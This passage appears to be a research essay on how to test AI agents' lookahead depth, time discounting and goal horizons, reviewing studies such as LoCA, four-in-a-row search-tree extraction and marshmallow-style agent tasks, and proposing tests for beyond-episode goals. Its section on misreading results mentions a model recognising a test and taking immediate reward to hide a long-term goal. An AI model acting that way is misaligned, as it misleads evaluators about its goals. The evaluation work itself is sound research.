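
Three of these agents switch at the same delay when R = 2, so a test with one reward size can't distinguish them. The tester has to keep raising R until the switch point stops moving. The delay where it stops is the agent's lookahead depth, and its movement before then shows how the agent discounts future rewards.

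If the switch point never stops moving, the agent is not necessarily searching deeply, because an accurate value function can replace search. The test measures search depth only when the agent has no stored value for the later reward.

*Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation* (Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues, 2017) simulated a similar choice. An agent could collect a reward of 4 at every step or follow a path that gave 1,000 once every six steps and nothing in between. The agent was given the rules and planned with a tree search up to ten steps deep. It had to search at least seven steps ahead to find the 1,000. Over 200 steps, it always took the small reward when the discount factor γ was 0.4 or less, for a total of 792, and always followed the long path when γ was 0.6 or more, for a total of 33,000. At γ = 0.5, it sometimes took one and sometimes the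 other.

Lamont and colleagues suggest that at γ = 0.5 the two options were close in value and the search, which relies on random samples, could not reliably pick the better one. But at that discount factor the long path is worth about twice as much as the other option, even if the reward of 1,000 arrives as late as the seventh step, so an exact planner would have taken it. The switch point therefore depends on the quality of the search as well as on the discount factor.

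The simulation also shows why testers should record actions rather than plans. With one setting of hyperbolic discounting, the agent planned at every step to take the small reward once more and then leave for the large one, but it never left.

### Changing what lies ahead

A tester can check whether an agent plans afresh or relies on stored values by changing something ahead of it after training, so that the stored values are out of date.

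The idea comes from psychology. In the 1980s, Adams, Dickinson and other researchers trained animals to work for food, then paired the food with an injection that made them ill. As *Place vs. Response Learning* explains, researchers call the behaviour a habit if the animal keeps working for the food and goal-directed if it stops.

In *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) designed a task that separates planning from model-free learning in people. Each trial has two choices. The first leads to one of two situations, each with its own pair of options, and the second brings a reward or nothing. Suppose option A usually leads to situation X, but this time it leads to Y, where the person wins a reward. A model-free learner picks A again because A was followed by a reward. *Conflict and competition between model-based and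 model-free control* describes such a learner as ignoring how first choices lead to second situations. A planner picks option B because it usually leads to Y. People's choices reflected both influences.

Changing a reward is not the strictest version of this test. An agent may store how often it expects to visit each later state, a record that researchers call a *successor representation*, and keep the rewards separately:

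$$v_\pi(s) = \sum_{s'} M_\pi(s,s')\,R(s')$$

M is the expected number of visits to state s′ after starting from s, with later visits discounted. If the reward at s′ drops, the agent updates one number and the values of all earlier states change at once, without any search. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* describes how choices that look planned can arise this way. If someone instead blocks the path to s′, M becomes wrong, and the agent keeps heading for a state it can no longer reach. *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* reports that people also have trouble with such changes.

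*Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* uses both versions. Participants learned two sequences of three stimuli, each sequence ending in a reward. They then saw the sequences again from the second stimulus on, with either the rewards or the third stimuli swapped. Finally, they chose between the two starting stimuli, which they had not seen since the change.

A version for AI agents could work as follows:

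1. Find a fork where the trained agent reliably prefers one route, and freeze its weights.
2. Remove the reward or block the path n steps along that route.
3. Tell the agent about the change or show it the changed place, but don't let it travel there from the fork.
4. Put the agent at the fork and record its first action.
5. Repeat for different values of n, and include changes that should make no difference to the choice.

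Suppose the agent changes its first action when n is 3 but not when n is 8, although it reacts correctly if it starts right beside the change. The tester can conclude that new information affects the agent's choices from three steps away but not from eight. This does not prove that the agent searches step by step, since its network might have learned to recognise a blocked corridor without searching. Probes and interventions on the network's activations could help show whether it searches.

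### A revaluation test for reinforcement learning agents

The best-developed test of this kind for reinforcement learning is Local Change Adaptation, or LoCA. *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues, 2022) presents an improved version. An agent first learns a task with two goals, worth 4 and 2. The researchers then cut the first goal's reward to 1 and keep the agent in a small zone around that goal while it trains. They regularly test it from starting points across the environment. An agent that adapts heads for the second goal from almost everywhere, even though it has not trained in most of those places since the change. As a control, the agent can then train on the new rewards across the whole environment. If it still fails, it may simply be unable to learn the new task.

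Good performance on a single task does not predict how well a method adapts when the task changes. Wan and colleagues compared three simple methods that learn a model of the environment. All three learned the original task about equally fast, but only one adapted to the change. Another updated only the value of its current state, so what it learned in the zone did not change its values for states outside it. The third had learned to predict two steps ahead assuming it would keep following its old policy.

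*The LoCA Regret* (2020) reports that MuZero also fell short of ideal behaviour in the original version of the test, though it did much better than a model-free method. PlaNet and DreamerV2, two agents that plan or train inside a learned model, both failed the improved version. The experience they kept for training still contained the outdated reward. Clearing this experience did not help, because the agents then forgot what lay outside the zone.

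*Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) largely solved this problem by deleting old experience only from places similar to those the agent had just seen. PlaNet and DreamerV2 both adapted much better with this change, so their earlier failure came from how they stored experience rather than from a short planning horizon.

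LoCA lets the agent keep learning after the change, unlike the test with frozen weights. Passing LoCA shows that the agent can apply new information in places it has not revisited, but the test does not measure how many steps the agent looks ahead before a move.

### Fitting a search depth to recorded games

Researchers can also estimate lookahead from ordinary play. Van Opheusden and colleagues (2023) did this for people playing four-in-a-row, where players take turns placing pieces on a 4 × 9 board to line up four. Their model scores positions by features such as three pieces in a row, explores the most promising moves first, and has a parameter that controls when the search stops. They fitted the model to people's moves and inferred a depth of 4 to 6 plies (moves by either player), with more expert players searching deeper. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*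 puts the average setting at 636 rounds of search, or a depth of about five.

*Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapted the method to language models. The researchers had 27 models play each other and analysed the 14 whose full written reasoning they could read. Another model, GPT-5, turned each piece of reasoning into a tree of the moves it considered. The trees' average maximum depth ranged from 1.00 to 3.48 plies across models. Models that considered more first moves won more often, but once the researchers accounted for this, depth made no detectable difference.

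They then tested how much the deeper moves influenced the choice. In one of their models, the value of a position on the player's turn is

$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\,h(s) + \gamma \max_{s'} V(s')$$

where h is the score of the position itself and s′ is a position one move later in the tree. On the opponent's turn, the minimum replaces the maximum. With γ = 1, only the ends of the tree count, and with γ = 0, only the position right after the first move does. The best fit was close to zero for every language model. For people, van Opheusden and colleagues had found the opposite, that a model with deeper search predicted moves better.

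Chen and colleagues also deleted parts of three language models' written reasoning and had each model choose its move again. Removing everything about the chosen move changed the choice in 32% to 60% of turns. Restoring only the paragraphs about that move and its immediate consequences reduced this to between 2.5% and 4.5%. Restoring the deeper analysis as well made almost no further difference.

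This is good evidence that the deeper text added little to the decision once the shallower text was there, but weaker evidence that the models did not look ahead. A paragraph about immediate consequences can include a conclusion that came from deeper lookahead, and a network can do some lookahead internally without writing it down. The comparison with people is also uneven, because the researchers inferred how far people looked ahead from their moves but read the models' depth from text.

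A fitted depth also depends on the scoring function. If the function gives a high score to a strong position that the real player found by searching, the fitted depth will be too shallow. The fitted depth is therefore evidence about which model best predicts the moves, not a direct count of the steps the player considered.

### What language models choose when they can wait

Several studies have measured language models' time preferences with questions about money. *Utility Engineering* (2025) offered models $1,000 now or between half and 30 times as much after 1 to 60 months. For each delay n, the researchers estimated M(n), the multiple of $1,000 that a model valued as much as $1,000 now. The discount curve is 1/M(n). If a model is indifferent between $1,000 now and $2,000 in a year, it gives money a year away half the weight of money now.

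A hyperbolic curve fitted GPT-4o's choices closely, while an exponential one fitted poorly. The hyperbolic fit improved with model size, which the paper takes as a sign that larger models place considerable weight on the future. The curve's shape alone can't show this, because a hyperbolic discounter with a discount rate of k = 1 per month gives money six months away only a seventh of the weight it gives money now.

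The main analysis also excluded models whose answers did not produce a consistent curve, and such models may be common. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that most of the models it tested, including several trained to reason at length, did not wait more often when the premium was larger or the delay was shorter, so a discount rate has little meaning for those models.

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) found that language models were more patient than people on a standard questionnaire. The models' discount rate, k, was below 0.005, compared with about 0.013 for people. If k is measured per day, as is usual for this questionnaire, a reward loses half its value after about 77 days for people and more than 200 days for the models. Written reasoning made a model with 4 billion parameters less patient and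 one with 8 billion more patient.

The researchers also tested whether 30 models could respect a deadline. The models chose between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years. When the deadline was one to five years away, only the $20,000 could pay out in time. Qwen3-4B chose the later sum about half the time, depending largely on the order of the options. Only leading commercial models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and the Claude models, chose correctly in 95% to 100% of cases. The smaller Claude models seemed to use a simple rule that failed at longer horizons. A low discount rate on a questionnaire therefore doesn't guarantee sensible choices about time.

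Such answers may also imitate people. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), a model explained its switch to the later reward by describing how humans tend to value immediate rewards. The wording of the question matters too. *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2026) presents the offer as a user's and asks what the user should choose, so the answer is advice and may not reflect what the model would do for a goal of its own. It also varies the sums of money while holding their ratio fixed, which can show whether a model is reacting to large numbers rather than to the delay.

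Behaviour over many steps is better evidence than a single answer. Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, based a 20-step task on the marshmallow test of children's self-control. At each step, an agent could take a reward of 1 and end the run, or keep waiting for a reward of 2 at the end. Agents waited to the end in 82.4% of 84,540 runs with eight models. If they were weighing the rewards with a constant discount factor γ per step, γ would have to be above 0.966 for them to wait.

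Agents took the smaller reward at the start in 6.2% of runs and later in another 11.4%. Impatience can't explain the later choices, because waiting becomes more attractive to both exponential and hyperbolic discounters as the larger reward gets closer. An agent that waits at step 1 should therefore also wait at step 15. The later choices show inconsistency, which a test with only one decision would miss.

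### Whether the agent is trying

An agent can fail to reach a distant reward because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) separates these by defining goal-directedness as an agent's tendency to use its abilities toward a goal. The researchers measure those abilities on subtasks and compare them with performance on the whole task. For example, suppose an agent can measure accurately enough that repeated measurements would give it a 90% chance of success. If it measures only once and succeeds 60% of the time, the shortfall suggests that it isn't fully using its abilities.

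*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) compares an agent's actions with an optimal policy, changes the environment to test whether the behaviour persists, and uses probes to look for information about the goal inside the model.

Neither measure gives a goal horizon, because an agent can pursue a goal with full effort and abandon it an hour later. They are most useful as controls. Before concluding that an agent doesn't value a reward 50 steps away, a tester should check that the agent can reach the reward and that it pursues the same reward when it is close.

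### Paying now for something after the episode

Testing for a beyond-episode goal requires an action that costs reward now and pays off only after the episode ends. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, built a small version in which the payoff comes one step after the reward the agent is supposed to maximise. The agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect, and its reward also depends on its previous choice:

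| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Cooperating always lowers the current reward by ½ and raises the next step's reward by 1. An agent trained with γ = 0 should defect, and ordinary policy-gradient agents almost always did. The result often changed when the researchers added population-based training, which trains many agents at once and regularly replaces the worst with copies of the best. Agents that had been cooperating tended to score higher, so the selection favoured them even though each agent was trained only on immediate reward.

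However, Q-learning also settled on cooperating 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs with γ = 0, which gives future rewards no weight. An agent that usually cooperates has usually cooperated on the previous step too, so it mostly receives a reward of 0 when it cooperates and can credit that choice with a benefit that came from the previous one. A positive result therefore needs further checks before it counts as evidence of a longer goal horizon.

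A test for more capable agents could extend this design:

1. Train the agent on separate episodes, with no reward for anything that happens after an episode ends.
2. Freeze its weights and add an optional action that costs a little reward now, such as spending 5 coins to put 50 in a store.
3. Vary when the store pays out: before the episode ends, after it ends or never.
4. Give the agent the same information in each version apart from the time of the payout, and shuffle names and positions.
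5. Compare how often it pays, then vary the cost and how long after the episode the payout comes.

| Payout within the episode | Payout after the episode | No payout | Reasonable conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usually pays | Rarely pays | Rarely pays | No sign of a beyond-episode goal in this setting |
| Usually pays | Often pays | Rarely pays | The agent gives up reward for something after the episode |
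| Rarely pays | Rarely pays | Rarely pays | None, because the agent may not understand the offer or want the coins |
| Usually pays | Usually pays | Usually pays | The agent pays for some other reason |

The comparison needs enough runs. If an agent pays by mistake 5% of the time, 200 runs of each version can reliably detect only a difference of about 8 percentage points or more. A weak or rare long-term goal could easily produce a smaller difference.

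The delayed reward also has to come after the episode ends. Carlsmith's definition of an episode includes any later period whose results developers use for training.

### Ways to misread the results

**An agent that often fails to reach later rewards can look like one that discounts them.** Suppose an agent values later rewards fully but has a 10% chance of failing at each step. If it accounts for this risk, it switches at 6.6 steps for R = 2, exactly like an agent with γ = 0.9 that never fails. Testers can tell the two apart by making the later reward certain, or by measuring how often the agent reaches it when no other reward is available. Knowledge-graph agents that fell into myopic traps might likewise have valued the distant answer but failed to identify which link led to it.

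**A prompt can set the horizon.** An instruction to maximise profit over the next year gives a model a year-long goal for that task, whatever horizon it would otherwise have. A persona can also change how a model explains its choice. Among agents that took the early reward in Bogdanov and colleagues' task, those playing a child attributed the choice to impulse or craving 53.8% of the time, while those playing an older person did so 18.7% of the time and mostly cited costs and benefits. A result from one prompt supports conclusions only about the model under that prompt, so testers who want to generalise have to vary the wording and include versions that don't mention time.

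**The model may recognise the test.** Language models are trained on text about the marshmallow test, including praise for children who wait. The task also used the words "I eat the marshmallow" for taking the reward, so a model may have waited because that was the expected answer, not because it preferred to wait. In a beyond-episode test, a model that understands its situation may take the immediate coins to protect a long-term goal, as Carlsmith warns, so refusing the later reward is weak evidence that it has no such goal. Making the offers look like ordinary work reduces this problem.

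**Memorised plans can look like foresight.** A model that has memorised a chess opening can play ten good moves in a row without considering their consequences. Chen and colleagues chose four-in-a-row partly because models have probably seen much less of it than of chess or Go. Changing a rule or moving a reward late in a familiar sequence tests for memorisation more directly, because a memorised plan then no longer works.

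**Step counts from different tasks aren't comparable.** *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* notes that planning depth has no unique definition. In its puzzles, people collect gems on a grid, and some puzzles can only be solved by planning up to eight gems ahead. Each gem may take several moves to reach, so eight gems could mean dozens of steps. Board-game plies, tool calls and tokens are also different units. OpenAI Five acted several times a second, while a language model agent's tool call can run for an hour. Comparisons of depth are therefore safest between agents on the same task, when steps are defined the same way.
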